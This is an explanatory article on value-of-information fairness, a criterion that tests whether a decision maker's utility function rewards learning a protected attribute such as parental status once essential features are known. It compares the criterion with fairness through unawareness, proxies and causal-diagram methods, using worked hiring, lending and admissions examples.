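# Value of information as a test of fair decisions between groups

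## Why leaving out the protected attribute does not make a decision rule fair

Value of information fairness is a criterion for decisions about people, such as whom to hire, admit or lend to, where someone chooses the decision rule by maximising a numerical score. It applies to the score, whereas most fairness criteria apply to the decisions. Once the decision maker knows the features that may legitimately determine the decision, learning an applicant's sex, race or parental status should not allow a higher score. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023) proposed the criterion in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, adding to the many existing definitions of a fair decision. The simplest of those definitions only requires leaving the sensitive characteristic out of the data, which is not enough to make a decision rule fair.

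### A hiring case

The motivating example of Jørgensen and colleagues is an employer who judges applicants only by their application material. Some applicants will take parental leave. The employer cares about both the quality and the amount of a person's work, and leave reduces the amount.

A *decision rule*, called a policy in technical papers, maps what the employer knows about an applicant to a decision. A *utility function* assigns a number to each combination of a decision and the facts about an applicant, and the employer picks the rule with the highest expected utility. Here, utility is zero for a rejected applicant and quality multiplied by amount of work for a hired one. The *protected attribute*, a characteristic that should not put people at a disadvantage, is parental leave, written S. A *proxy* is a permitted input that reveals the protected attribute, as a year's gap in a CV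 might.

Some invented numbers show what can happen when the application form has no box for parental leave. Suppose there is one post, and leave cuts the first year from twelve months of work to eight. The first applicant would produce 10 units a month, and a gap in her CV puts the chance of leave at 60%. The second would produce 9 units a month, and the chance of leave is 10%. Their expected outputs are:

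- first applicant: 10 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 12) = 96
- second applicant: 9 × (0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 12) = 104.4

The employer hires the second applicant, although the first does better work, only because the CV gap leads the employer to assume different chances of leave for the two. If the employer had assumed the same chance for both, whatever that chance was, it would have hired the first.

The decision maker in this example need not dislike parents. Economists call it *statistical discrimination* when a decision maker treats people differently because group membership predicts something the decision maker values, and *taste-based discrimination* when the decision maker values group membership itself. Deleting the attribute from the data removes neither motive. As long as the decision maker gains from predicting who will take leave, the best available rule will use any inputs that help predict it.

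### How other inputs give the attribute away

Leaving out the protected attribute is usually called *fairness through unawareness*. The survey *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) illustrates it with résumés that omit gender and ethnicity, and describes it as generally insufficient because other inputs, such as location, still carry that information. Sometimes a single input is enough to reveal the attribute, and *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the name on a résumé as an example.

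More often the information is spread thinly over many inputs. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) give the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which at the time of writing had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is almost no evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history is good evidence. In an idealised case, there are two groups of equal size and a set of independent, normally distributed features, each with group averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. One feature then identifies a person's group correctly 54% of the time, a hundred features 84%, and four hundred 98%. In a data set of that kind the protected attribute is redundant. If an engineer deletes it and retrains a classifier that relied on it, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan expect the result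 to be essentially the same classifier, with the attribute now encoded in the other columns.

Deleting the proxies too requires a way to recognise them, and lenders, who work under strict discrimination law, have tried to find one. Sharma (2026), writing at the lender Upstart in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, starts from a feature's *proxy capacity*, which is how far the protected attribute can be recreated from that feature. Correlation is a poor measure of this. Suppose a yes-or-no feature is "no" for everyone outside a group and "yes" for a few people inside it. The overall correlation may be slight, yet every "yes" identifies a member, and a flexible model can treat those people differently. Sharma therefore looks for the value or range of a feature in which group members are most concentrated, and compares that concentration with a threshold.

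The threshold for calling a feature a proxy has to depend on the size of the group. If a feature counted as a proxy only when 95% of the people in some range of its values belonged to the group, it would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group making up half the population, and by about 614 for a group making up 3%. The test would therefore nearly always miss proxies for small minorities. Sharma instead fixes the multiplier and lets the threshold vary with the size of the group.

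This kind of measurement covers features that act as proxies on their own, but not the hundred weak features acting together. Dropping a feature like length of credit history, which reveals age but also bears on repayment, makes a lender's predictions less accurate. Sharma instead adjusts such features so that they reveal less. Lenders also keep some strong correlates on purpose. Credit scores differ clearly between demographic groups in the United States, but reviewers have accepted them as legitimate. Measuring the strength of a proxy cannot settle whether its use is legitimate, because that depends on what ought to count in a lending decision.

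### The case for deleting it anyway

Höltgen and Oliver (2025) partly defend deleting the protected attribute in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*. They start from *model multiplicity*, which means that many models trained on the same data can be about equally accurate while treating groups quite differently. A model without the protected attribute may be among the accurate ones, so deleting the attribute may barely reduce accuracy.

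Researchers trained two common kinds of model, logistic regression and gradient-boosted decision trees, with and without the protected attribute. The data were US census records on income and employment and Swiss records on unemployed people, and the attributes were sex, race and citizenship. Leaving the attribute out never reduced accuracy by as much as 1%, and sometimes increased it. The gap between groups in the rate of favourable classifications shrank by 15 to 80%.

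Höltgen and Oliver used only education and sex to predict whether New Yorkers earned at least $50,000. Their model predicted high earnings for men with at least an associate's degree and women with at least a master's, so it classified 47.7% of men and 21.2% of women as high earners. Without sex as an input, the figures were 38.9% for men and 44.9% for women (more of the women held advanced degrees), and accuracy fell only from 70.0% to 69.9%. Including sex changed the classifications this much partly because logistic regression adds a fixed amount for group membership before converting the total into a probability. An amount that raises a probability from 90% to 95% would raise one from 50%, where the decision flips, to 68%. The average difference the model fits between groups therefore changes the probabilities of borderline people most.

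The same authors also looked at a planned Austrian system for sorting jobseekers, which used gender as an input and would have refused costly training to those with the worst predicted prospects. They approximated it with the Swiss data. With gender as an input, the boosted trees put 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men in the excluded category. Without it, the shares were 6.1% and 4.5%, and the model ranked people by risk almost exactly as well.

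Höltgen and Oliver's experiments are good evidence against adding every available attribute on the assumption that more data must serve everyone better. But, as they say, this doesn't show that deleting an attribute makes a rule fair. Their data sets had between nine and 28 other features, far less information than a browsing history, yet a gap between women and men remained in the jobseeker exercise. They also didn't question the choice of what to predict. A model that predicts income or employment without using sex can still serve a purpose that gives people a reason to guess it.

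### Criteria that constrain the decision rule

Much of the research since has looked for a stronger requirement than leaving out the protected attribute. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2018) sort the resulting definitions of fairness into those that limit disparities in the effects of decisions and those that limit the influence of protected characteristics on decisions. Four of these definitions are important to compare with value of information fairness.

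- Demographic parity requires the same rate of positive decisions in every group. A college that admits 30% of its male applicants must admit 30% of its female applicants.
- Equalised odds applies that requirement separately among people who are alike in the outcome that matters. Those who would graduate must have the same chance of admission whatever their group, and so must those who would not.
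- Calibration concerns predicted probabilities. Of the people to whom a model assigns a 70% chance of graduating, 70% should graduate, in each group.
- Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's chance of a given decision would have been the same had the protected attribute been different, with everything the attribute influences changed accordingly.

These conditions constrain decisions or predictions but do not change the utility function. An employer who accepts demographic parity keeps the same goals and now looks for the most profitable rule that parity allows. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that this search can lead to decisions as objectionable as those the constraint was meant to prevent.

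### Judging what the rule is chosen to maximise

Jørgensen and colleagues instead put the fairness requirement on the utility function and then maximise that function. The requirement uses *essential features*, written F, which may legitimately determine the decision even if they are strongly correlated with the protected attribute. In the hiring case, they treat quality of work as essential. The employer does not have to be able to observe an essential feature when making the decision. The variables available at that time, here the application material, are the *usable inputs*.

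The check is to ask whether an employer who already knew each applicant's quality of work for certain would still benefit from learning about parental leave. The formal test makes this thought experiment exact. Suppose two applicants would each produce 10 units a month, but one will be on leave for four months. Under the original utility function, that applicant is worth 80 and the other 120, so the information is useful and the function fails. If the utility function counts only quality, both applicants are worth 10, learning about leave changes nothing, and the function passes.

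The change also solves the problem of the CV gap. The gap was useful because it predicted months of absence, which no longer enter the score. The employer can leave it in the file, and it will affect the decision only to the extent that it predicts quality of work. The employer therefore doesn't need to find every proxy, which is necessary when relying on deletion but rarely achieved.

The employer also clearly gives something up, because the new utility function ignores months of work, which had some value to the business. An employer might object that the amount of work is itself a legitimate consideration. If so, the original function would pass, since it would depend only on essential features and the decision. The criterion can't settle this dispute, but applying it means someone has to openly defend counting absence against a parent. I think that is better than leaving the dispute hidden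 in the choice of which columns to delete.

### Where the proposal comes from

Jørgensen and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2023 and a third version in September 2026. It has since appeared in the *Journal of Causal Inference* (volume 14, issue 1), according to an EconPapers listing updated in November 2026. Peters sits on that journal's editorial board but, according to the paper, took no part in the review. The three authors regard the criterion as necessary for fairness but not sufficient, so a utility function that passes can still lead to a rule that most people would call unfair, particularly when the usable inputs are poor.

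### Worth nothing, or worth the same

Value of information fairness concerns the worth of learning who is a parent, given the essential features. It differs from the demand that information be worth the same for every group. Suppose the employer sets a work sample that separates strong from weak applicants well among people without children but badly among parents. The sample is then worth more to the employer when the applicant has no children, and able parents have less chance to show what they can do. The second demand addresses this difference in the quality of the evidence.

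A utility function that counts only quality of work satisfies value of information fairness even if the work sample is much more useful for one group than another. If an employer wants only to avoid hiring parents, a work sample has zero value for every group, but the utility function fails the test because learning who is a parent is worth a great deal. The first case calls for a better work sample, and the second for a different utility function.

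## Calculating what it is worth to know a person's group

The value of information depends on who is making the decision, what they already know, and which actions they can choose from. In 1966, Ronald Howard proposed calculating it as the highest expected utility the decision maker can reach with the information minus the highest they can reach without it.

Let S be the protected attribute and M the variables that the decision maker already knows. Then:

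value of S given M = (highest expected utility of any rule that can use M and S) − (highest expected utility of any rule that can use only M)

The two terms usually involve different rules, because a decision maker who learns something new can change the rule to use it. *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) has an example that amounts to guessing a coin toss, with a utility of 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who sees the coin gets 1, and someone who doesn't gets 0.5 on average, so seeing the coin is worth 0.5.

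The result is in the units of the utility function, so doubling every utility doubles it. Jørgensen and colleagues avoid this problem by using only the sign of the difference. They define S as having value of information relative to M if the first term is strictly larger than the second. They also allow M to contain variables that nobody could observe in time for the decision, which may include the essential features.

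### The parental leave case in numbers

This calculation uses invented figures for the hiring case. Quality of work, Q, is 1 or 2 with equal probability. Half of all applicants will take parental leave, and leave is independent of quality, so the four combinations of quality and leave are equally common. Weekly hours over the first year, W, average 30 for those who take leave and 40 for those who don't. Hiring an applicant brings the employer Q × W minus a fixed hiring cost, and rejecting one brings 0.

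| Applicant | Q × W | Utility of hiring at cost 36 | Utility of hiring at cost 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality 1, leave | 30 | −6 | 10 |
| Quality 1, no leave | 40 | 4 | 20 |
| Quality 2, leave | 60 | 24 | 40 |
| Quality 2, no leave | 80 | 44 | 60 |

An employer who knows only an applicant's quality expects 35 hours from everybody. At the first cost, 36, applicants of quality 1 bring 35 − 36 = −1 on average, so the employer rejects them all. Applicants of quality 2 bring 70 − 36 = 34 on average. The best the employer can do, averaged over all applicants, is (0 + 34) / 2 = 17.

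If the employer also knows who will take leave, it can hire the applicants of quality 1 who won't. The average becomes (0 + 4 + 24 + 44) / 4 = 18, so knowing about leave is worth 1 per applicant.

The value of the information doesn't show who gains or loses from it. At a cost of 36, the employer rejects applicants of quality 1 who take leave whether or not it knows about leave, but knowing leads it to hire those of quality 1 who don't. At a cost of 34, the information is also worth exactly 1 (19.5 minus 18.5), but its effect is to make the employer reject applicants of quality 1 who take leave, when it would have hired everyone if it knew only quality.

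### Why the value is never negative

An employer who learns about leave can still ignore it and use any rule based only on quality. The best rule available with this information therefore can't be worse than the best rule without it.

I. J. Good published a short proof of the general result in 1967, and Torsell (2024) goes through it step by step in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The proof depends on a fact about tables of numbers, which we can illustrate with the applicants of quality 1 at a cost of 36. Each entry in the table is the utility of a decision multiplied by the probability of its column.

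| Decision | Leave (probability ½) | No leave (probability ½) | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hire | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Reject | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the information, the decision-maker must choose one row for all columns, and the best row total is 0. With it, they can choose the better entry in each column, 0 in the first and 2 in the second, for a total of 2. This can never do worse than choosing a single row, and here it gains 2. Because half of all applicants have quality 1, the gain per applicant is 1.

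The same table shows when information is worth nothing. If one row has the best entry in every column (ties are allowed), choosing the best entry in each column gives the same total as choosing that row. The protected attribute is therefore worth nothing if, for each combination of values of the known variables, one decision is best whatever the attribute turns out to be.

Good wanted to answer the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. According to Torsell, others had found the answer before him. Frank Ramsey had a version in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result in 1954.

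The theorem requires an observation that is free and doesn't disturb the thing observed, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*. He illustrates this with a film joke in which a man lights a match to make sure it is dry. The decision maker must also expect to update its probabilities properly and then choose the best act. The theorem fails in some versions of decision theory, and *Can free evidence be bad?* argues that it doesn't extend to people whose beliefs are too vague to be described by a single probability.

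For hiring and lending, two practical exceptions seem more important. First, asking applicants about parental leave isn't free if it changes who applies or exposes the employer to a lawsuit. Second, the theorem is about the best possible rule when the probabilities are known. Adding an input can make a model fitted to limited data worse, which is consistent with Höltgen and Oliver's finding that leaving out the protected attribute sometimes raised accuracy. The value estimated from data can therefore be negative, even though the true value can't.

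### The result depends on the hiring threshold

At a cost of 20, every applicant in the first table is worth hiring. The employer hires everyone whether or not it knows about leave, and the average utility is 32.5 in both cases, so knowing about leave is worth 0. The employer still rates leave-takers lower, at 10 against 20 for quality 1 and 40 against 60 for quality 2, but this difference never changes a decision.

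| Hiring cost | Best average utility knowing Q | Best average utility knowing Q and leave | Worth of knowing about leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 0 |
| 36 | 17 | 18 | 1 |
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 70 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Information about leave has value only when the cost is between 30 and 40, where it can change the decision about applicants of quality 1, or between 60 and 80, where it can change the decision about applicants of quality 2. The employer's preference for people who don't take leave is equally strong in every row of the table.

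The version of this example in Jørgensen and colleagues has no hiring cost and no limit on the number of hires. If quality and hours are both positive, the employer gains from every hire and never rejects anyone, so knowing about parental leave is worth nothing and the utility function passes the test it is supposed to fail. They say only that using leave "may" raise expected utility. That is right for their diagram in general, but in this example it can happen only if the employer has a reason to reject someone.

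A limit on the number of posts can also make the information valuable, just as a hiring cost can. Suppose hiring is free, but there are posts for only a quarter of the applicants. If the employer knows only quality, it picks at random among the applicants of quality 2 and gets an average of 70 per post. If it also knows who will take leave, it picks only those of quality 2 who won't, and gets 80 per post. If there are posts for half the applicants, it hires everyone of quality 2 in either case, so the information is again worthless.

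This is partly because there are only two levels of quality. If quality could be anything between 1 and 2, then at a cost of 50 there would be applicants of quality 1.5, who bring 60 without leave and 45 with it, so whether they were hired would depend on leave. With finely graded applicants, somebody is usually close to the threshold. But at a cost of 20 even the worst applicant is clearly worth hiring, so the value stays at 0.

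An employer could therefore pass the test in a year when it hires nearly everyone and fail it the next year, when wages have risen or more people have applied, without changing how it rates parents. Anyone checking a utility function has to state the costs and the number of posts, and should ideally check a range of them, because passing at one threshold is only weak evidence of passing at others.

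### Scoring predictions by squared error

Many systems produce a number, such as a predicted risk or grade, and somebody else makes the decision. The prediction, D, then counts as the decision in the calculation, and a common utility function is minus the squared error, −(D − Y)², where Y is the actual outcome. Jørgensen and colleagues use this function when they apply their criterion to criminal risk scores.

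With squared error, the best prediction is the average outcome among people who are alike on the known variables. Call that average E[Y | M], or E[Y | M, S] if the protected attribute is known too. The formula for the value then simplifies:

value of S given M = average of (E[Y | M, S] − E[Y | M])²

This is the average squared distance the predictions move when S becomes known. It is zero only if no prediction moves, except in cases with probability zero.

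In the leave example, suppose the employer predicts Q × W. For someone of quality 1, the prediction is 35 if the employer doesn't know about leave and 30 or 40 if they do, so the squared distance between the two predictions is 25. For someone of quality 2, the prediction moves from 70 to 60 or 80, and the squared distance is 100. The average is 62.5 whether hiring costs 20 or 36, so squared error can show a difference between the groups even when that difference doesn't affect who is hired.

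Squared error still doesn't capture everything. If two groups have the same average outcome but one is much more variable, knowing which group a person belongs to doesn't reduce the expected squared error. If someone later uses a cut-off to turn the predictions into yes-or-no decisions, the value of S for those decisions depends on the cut-off, as before.

### Worthless for one purpose or for all purposes

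Value of information fairness is assessed for one utility function. A stricter test would require that knowing the protected attribute have no value to the decision maker under any utility function.

Hedman, Alger and colleagues (2026), in *FairBED*, use a condition of this kind to decide which data to collect. They imagine a fair world in which the quantity of interest is unrelated to the sensitive attribute, such as insurance risk to skin pigmentation. Someone who starts out believing the two are unrelated may conclude otherwise after seeing observations from the actual world. Hedman and colleagues measure the relation by *mutual information*, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero only if the two are independent.

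If the mutual information is zero given the data, someone who knows the sensitive attribute and someone who doesn't provably have the same best actions under every loss function (a utility function with its sign reversed). A weak relation does limited harm. If the mutual information is 0.02 in natural-logarithm units, the probabilities that the two people assign to any event differ by at most 0.1 on average.

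The guarantee covers losses that depend only on the action, the quantity of interest and any permitted background information. It doesn't cover a decision maker who cares about group membership itself, because membership is then part of the loss. For example, someone who dislikes parents will always find it useful to know who is a parent.

Independence is both necessary and sufficient for S to be worthless under all those loss functions. If S changes the probability of some event even slightly, someone could offer a bet on the event at odds between the two probabilities, and knowing S would determine whether to take it. A hiring cost of 36 works like such a bet on an applicant of quality 1, but a cost of 20 does not.

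The stricter demand can't be met for parental leave, because leave reduces working hours by definition. It makes more sense for a data set that its owner will release to strangers, because the owner can't know their aims.

### Reading the answer from a causal diagram

Often nobody knows the probabilities well enough to calculate the value, but people know roughly what influences what. A *causal diagram* records that knowledge as arrows between variables. The kind used here, a causal influence diagram, also has a node for the decision and one for the utility. Arrows into the decision come from the variables the decision maker can see.

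Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, illustrate the use of such a diagram with a system that recommends how many calories to eat. The right intake depends on physical activity, which the system can't measure. It sees only a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated entirely from that count. The step count is useful, but the estimated distance adds nothing once the system has the step count. Knowing the person's actual activity would also be useful, so the system has a reason to infer it from the steps, just as a system can have a reason to infer a protected attribute from a proxy.

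The general method is *d-separation*, a rule for working out from the arrows alone when one variable can carry information about another. It looks at every path between the two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows at first, and checks whether the known variables block the path. A path consists of three patterns:

- In a chain, A → B → C, information passes from A to C unless B is known. Activity → steps → estimated distance is a chain, so knowing the steps blocks it.
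- In a fork, A ← B → C, the common cause B makes A and C related unless B is known. Age could be a fork between a gap in a CV and future parental leave.
- In a collider, A → B ← C, the path is blocked by default. It opens if B, or something that B influences, is known.

Colliders are the least intuitive of the three. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a music school that predicts who will pass a final test from the result of an initial test. Musical aptitude affects both tests, and is equally common among women and men. The initial test is biased: among people with high aptitude, 100% of men pass it but only 90% of women do. Without any test result, knowing a person's gender doesn't help the school predict their aptitude. But a man who failed the initial test must have low aptitude, whereas a woman who failed it may still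 have high aptitude. Gender and aptitude both have arrows into the initial test, so knowing its result makes them dependent.

Known variables d-separate two other variables if they block every path between them, in which case neither of the two can provide further information about the other. To test whether S can have value given M, an analyst can replace the existing arrows into the decision with an arrow from each variable in M, then look for an unblocked path between S and the utility. If no such path exists, S has no value given M for any set of probabilities and any utility function that fit the diagram. Otherwise, S has positive value for at least some of them.

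In the leave case, M is quality of work. Leave influences hours, which influence utility. Hours are unknown, so this chain is open and information about leave can have value. If the utility function no longer depends on hours, the path doesn't reach utility, and information about leave has no value whatever the numbers are. For the same reason, a utility function that depends only on essential features and the decision always passes the test of Jørgensen and colleagues.

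An open path shows only that a positive value is possible. The diagram is the same for hiring costs of 20 and 36, yet knowing about leave is worth nothing in one case and 1 in the other. A diagram can therefore show that a utility function passes the test, but showing that it fails requires numbers.

No condition based on the arrows alone could be more precise. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) proved this for single decisions, where earlier work had shown only that blocked paths mean zero value. An open path means that utility may vary with S, but the best achievable utility might still be the same with and without S. The proof therefore constructs, for every diagram with an open path, an example in which knowing S raises the best achievable utility. Van Merwijk and colleagues describe the construction as a task in which the decision maker has to match a hidden bit,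 and what it already knows is like an encrypted message for which the missing variable is the key. They extended the result to sequences of decisions, provided that the decision maker can choose each rule well without knowing which rules it followed earlier.

### Two universities with the same inputs

In 2019, before anyone had proposed value of information fairness, Everitt and colleagues used these diagrams to judge discrimination by the decision maker's goals. They started from admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where men had a higher admission rate than women because women applied to more competitive departments.

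They imagine two universities that consider which department an applicant has chosen. Both want good students. The first also wants to fit the right number of students into each department. The second secretly wants to change the balance of men and women, and admits fewer people to the departments that women tend to choose. In both cases, gender influences the choice of department, which influences admission. A fairness criterion that looks only at the causal path from gender to the decision therefore can't distinguish the two universities.

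The value of information can distinguish the two universities. Once the first university knows an applicant's department, it gains nothing from learning their gender. The second may gain, because its causal diagram has an arrow directly from gender to what the university is trying to maximise. Everitt and colleagues admit that an outsider may not know a university's real aims, but people who train a machine-learning system know its objective because they choose it.

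The two universities are a clear forerunner of the later criterion, but an important difference is that the known variables in this analysis are the inputs the decision maker actually has. If men and women never applied to the same departments, an applicant's department would identify their gender exactly. Being told the applicant's gender would then have zero value to the second university, even though it could discriminate perfectly.

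The same thing can happen to any test of whether forbidden data add predictive power to permitted data. A lender might argue that race adds none to the hundreds of variables it already uses. This proves little, since those variables may together already reveal race. Testing whether race adds predictive power to a short list of variables, such as income and past defaults, is more informative, but someone has to justify the list. Jørgensen and colleagues make that justification part of the criterion by requiring a choice of essential features.

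### Zero value and counterfactual fairness

Even if knowing a protected attribute has no value for a decision, the best decision rule may not be counterfactually fair, and the converse does not hold either. The 2021 paper by Everitt and colleagues gives an example.

In an invented example, a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which school a student attends, and the school influences the quality of their education and so their grades. Gender has no effect on grades. Once the university knows the school, knowing race has no further value, because race affects grades only through the school. But if a student's race had been different, they might have gone to a different school and received a different prediction. Every best rule is therefore counterfactually unfair, because it uses the school.

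If the predictor no longer receives the school as an input, the best rule cannot respond to race by any route, and the incentive for counterfactual unfairness disappears. But knowing race becomes valuable, because it would help to predict the education that the university can no longer observe.

In the first case the system already has the information it could use, while in the second it lacks that information. Everitt and colleagues treat the second case as a warning, because a new input that correlates with race could supply what is missing. A positive value of information is therefore a reason to expect that a system will use proxies if it gets them, but the value may also be zero because the system already has them.

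### Unfairness that comes from training

In 2022, Ashurst and colleagues applied the same calculation to the training of prediction models. Their paper looks for cases where training adds to the unfairness already in the data, which people often blame for unfair predictions. Its measure is the size of the gap between two groups' average predictions, minus the size of the gap between their average actual outcomes. A positive result means that the model has widened the gap.

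The first example is a hiring test for applicants with degrees in maths or statistics. Among the maths graduates, 51% pass, compared with 49% of the statistics graduates. Maths graduates make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the pass rates of men and women differ by only 0.012. If a model must predict "pass" or "fail" and is scored only on accuracy, it will predict that every maths graduate passes and every statistics graduate fails. The predicted pass rates of men and women then differ by 0.6, about fifty times as much.

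Gender has zero value of information here because it affects the result only through the degree, which the model already has. A value of zero therefore does not rule out this kind of exaggeration. The exaggeration comes from turning a difference of two percentage points into an all-or-nothing answer. Under squared error, the model would predict 0.51 and 0.49, and the gap in the predictions would equal the gap in the results.

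The connection is closer for squared error and other scores for which the best prediction is the average outcome. Ashurst and colleagues prove that, with these scores, training rewards widening the gap only if the protected attribute isn't among the model's inputs and could have value given those inputs. The biased music test meets both conditions. Women and men do equally well on the final test, but a model that sees only the initial result predicts a success rate about four percentage points lower for women, because it can't separate what a failed initial test indicates about aptitude from what it indicates about gender.

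Giving the model the applicant's gender removes the average gap. A failed test is weaker evidence about a woman than about a man, so the model raises its prediction for women who failed from about 0.1 to 0.14. This is a stronger argument against fairness through unawareness than the usual one about proxies, because here leaving out gender causes the unfairness.

The figure for women who passed the initial test falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, which a talented woman might reasonably resent. The result also requires a model that can output the average. If the school instead converts the predictions into offers using a cut-off of one half, everyone who passed the initial test gets an offer and everyone who failed doesn't, with or without gender as an input. Knowing gender then has no value again, and a gap of five percentage points between women and men remains.

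To see how common the problem is, Ashurst and colleagues generated random models with six variables. Among 1,000 models whose diagrams met the general conditions, 20% widened the gap by more than 0.01 when predictions were all-or-nothing. Among another 1,000 that met the tighter conditions for scores like squared error, 16% did. These results show only that the effect can occur without a carefully constructed example, because random models aren't a sample of real admissions or hiring systems.

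All of this takes the actual outcomes as the standard. In another of their examples, human reviewers score CVs. Both degrees deserve 5 points, but the reviewers add a point for men and subtract one for women. A model trained on those scores and given only the degree predicts 5.6 for maths and 4.4 for statistics, because most of the statisticians are women. If the model is also given gender, it stops penalising the statistics degree and reproduces the reviewers' scores exactly, with 6 for every man and 4 for every woman. The average gap between men and women grows from 0.72 to 2. Gender has value here because the model is rewarded for matching prejudiced reviewers, and it can match them perfectly when given gender.

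## The test of a utility function, and the choice of essential features

Jørgensen and colleagues calculate the worth of the protected attribute, S, relative to the essential features, F. They call a utility function *VoI-fair* (VoI stands for value of information) if S has no value to someone who already knows F:

value of S given F = 0

A utility function fails if this value is positive.

The calculation doesn't depend on which data are in the file, so an employer can't make a failing utility function pass by deleting a column. The decision must not influence the essential features, so in hiring, "quality of work" means the quality an applicant would deliver if hired. The same utility function can pass with one choice of F and fail with another.

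### Why the test doesn't start from the usable inputs

The employer will decide on the usable inputs, but a test that started from them would pass an employer who wants to avoid parents if the application form listed each applicant's children. As the case of the two universities showed, the attribute is worth nothing to a decision maker whose inputs already reveal it.

If we start from the usable inputs, the test can also fail a decision maker who ought to pass. Suppose a college wants able students but sees only school grades, and teachers have added 5 points to the grades of one group and taken 5 from the grades of another. A grade of 70 then means an ability of 65 in the favoured group and 75 in the other. The college would gain from knowing an applicant's group, so it would fail the test, even though it would use the information only to undo the teachers' bias. Jørgensen and colleagues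 think that using it this way may be right.

Starting from the essential features gives the expected answer in both cases. If quality of work is essential, the employer fails the test, because it would still want to know which of two equally good applicants has children. If ability is essential, the college passes, because it values applicants with an ability of 75 equally, whichever group they belong to.

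### What passes

A utility function that depends only on the decision and the essential features always passes the test, as the causal diagrams showed. For example, if only quality of work matters, the better decision about applicants of equal quality is the same whether or not they are parents.

A constant utility function also passes the test, whatever F is, because no information can improve the result when every decision is equally good. But an employer with a constant utility function has no reason to hire anybody in particular, so nobody would choose one for its own sake.

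A footnote in the paper gives a less harmless example. Suppose medical qualifications are the essential feature F, and a hospital's utility function scores each hired doctor as the negative of their qualifications. This function depends only on F and the decision, so it passes the test, and the hospital will hire the least qualified doctors it can find. The test restricts how the utility function may treat people who are alike in F, but not how it ranks people who differ in F. Jørgensen and colleagues say one has to reconsider the original utility function in such a case.

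A utility function can pass the test even if not everything in it is essential. In the paper's main medical example, the score for a hired applicant is a performance evaluation after the first year, which reflects the recovery rate of the applicant's patients and the opinions of colleagues. Only the recovery rate is essential. If colleagues rate members of one group higher for reasons unrelated to recovery, two applicants from different groups with the same recovery rate have different expected evaluations. Knowing their group is then useful, so the function fails. If colleagues' opinions vary for reasons unrelated to group, the function passes, even though a doctor's popularity still affects the score.

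### Two rules of thumb for choosing F

Jørgensen and colleagues treat the choice of essential features as a judgement that draws on knowledge of the field and on ethical intuitions. They offer two ways of thinking about it:

- An essential feature is one that it would be legitimate to use even if it turned out to be substantially correlated with the protected attribute.
- The essential features are a set such that, if the decision maker knew them all, it would be illegitimate to use the protected attribute as well.

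In the hospital example, let sex be the protected attribute. If patients treated by one sex recovered more often, the hospital would still have a good reason to hire on recovery rates, so recovery is essential by the first rule. If colleagues rated women lower, we would naturally doubt the ratings, so the same rule does not make them essential.

The second rule applies to the set as a whole and is better for detecting biased measurements. Once the hospital knows how well an applicant's patients would recover, it has no respectable use for the applicant's sex. But if F contained only the score on an entrance exam that understated women's skills, the hospital could defensibly use sex to correct the score. The score is therefore the wrong choice, and the skill it measures is a better one. Recovery rates could fail in the same way if the hospital gave its sickest patients mostly to women. The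 essential feature would then have to be recovery among comparable patients.

Working hours are a harder case, because an employer has an obvious reason to care about them. Jørgensen and colleagues argue that hiring to maximise quality times hours is incompatible with a 2019 EU directive, which prohibits treating workers less favourably because they have applied for or taken parental leave. Under the first rule, hours lost to leave are therefore not a legitimate reason to reject someone, so only quality of work is essential in the parental leave case. Hours may still be a legitimate basis for a different decision, such as how much to pay an hourly worker.

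### When the protected attribute is itself essential

For some decisions, the protected attribute is what ought to count. Jørgensen and colleagues give the example of child benefit, where parental status may be an essential feature. Their formal definition doesn't allow F to contain S, but they note that the criterion is trivially satisfied if it does. Someone who knows F then already knows who is a parent, so learning S has no value.

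Every utility function then passes the test for parental status, even that of an agency that preferred to pay child benefit to people without children. The test can still be useful for other attributes. For example, if parental status and number of children are the essential features, one could check whether the agency would gain from knowing a parent's race.

### Does the choice of F do all the ethical work?

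The main objection to the criterion is that it only returns the judgement someone put into it. Suppose a bank dislikes lending in certain postcodes, and its utility function subtracts a penalty for them from the expected repayment. If the bank declares both repayment and postcode essential, the function passes. Any utility function that doesn't take S as a direct input can pass in the same way, since anyone can add its inputs to F.

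Jørgensen and colleagues reply that other approaches to fairness need a similar choice. Even criteria that look purely statistical involve one. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2023) breaks common group criteria down into several normative choices, including a "claim differentiator", the features that justify giving some people more than others. Equality of opportunity, a relaxed form of equalised odds, compares groups only among people with a good outcome, such as applicants who would repay a loan. It therefore assumes that this outcome determines who has a claim to a positive decision, which people who adopt the criterion may never notice.

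The reply shows that the objection applies to the competitors too, but it doesn't help us choose F. The law sometimes does. Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* that the US Equal Pay Act allows pay differences between men and women that are explained by merit and seniority. US employment law also lets an employer defend a requirement that disadvantages a group by showing that the business needs it, but courts can reject that defense. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a power company required a high school diploma for transfers between jobs, which disadvantaged Black employees. The Supreme Court found that the diploma had no bearing on people's ability to do the jobs.

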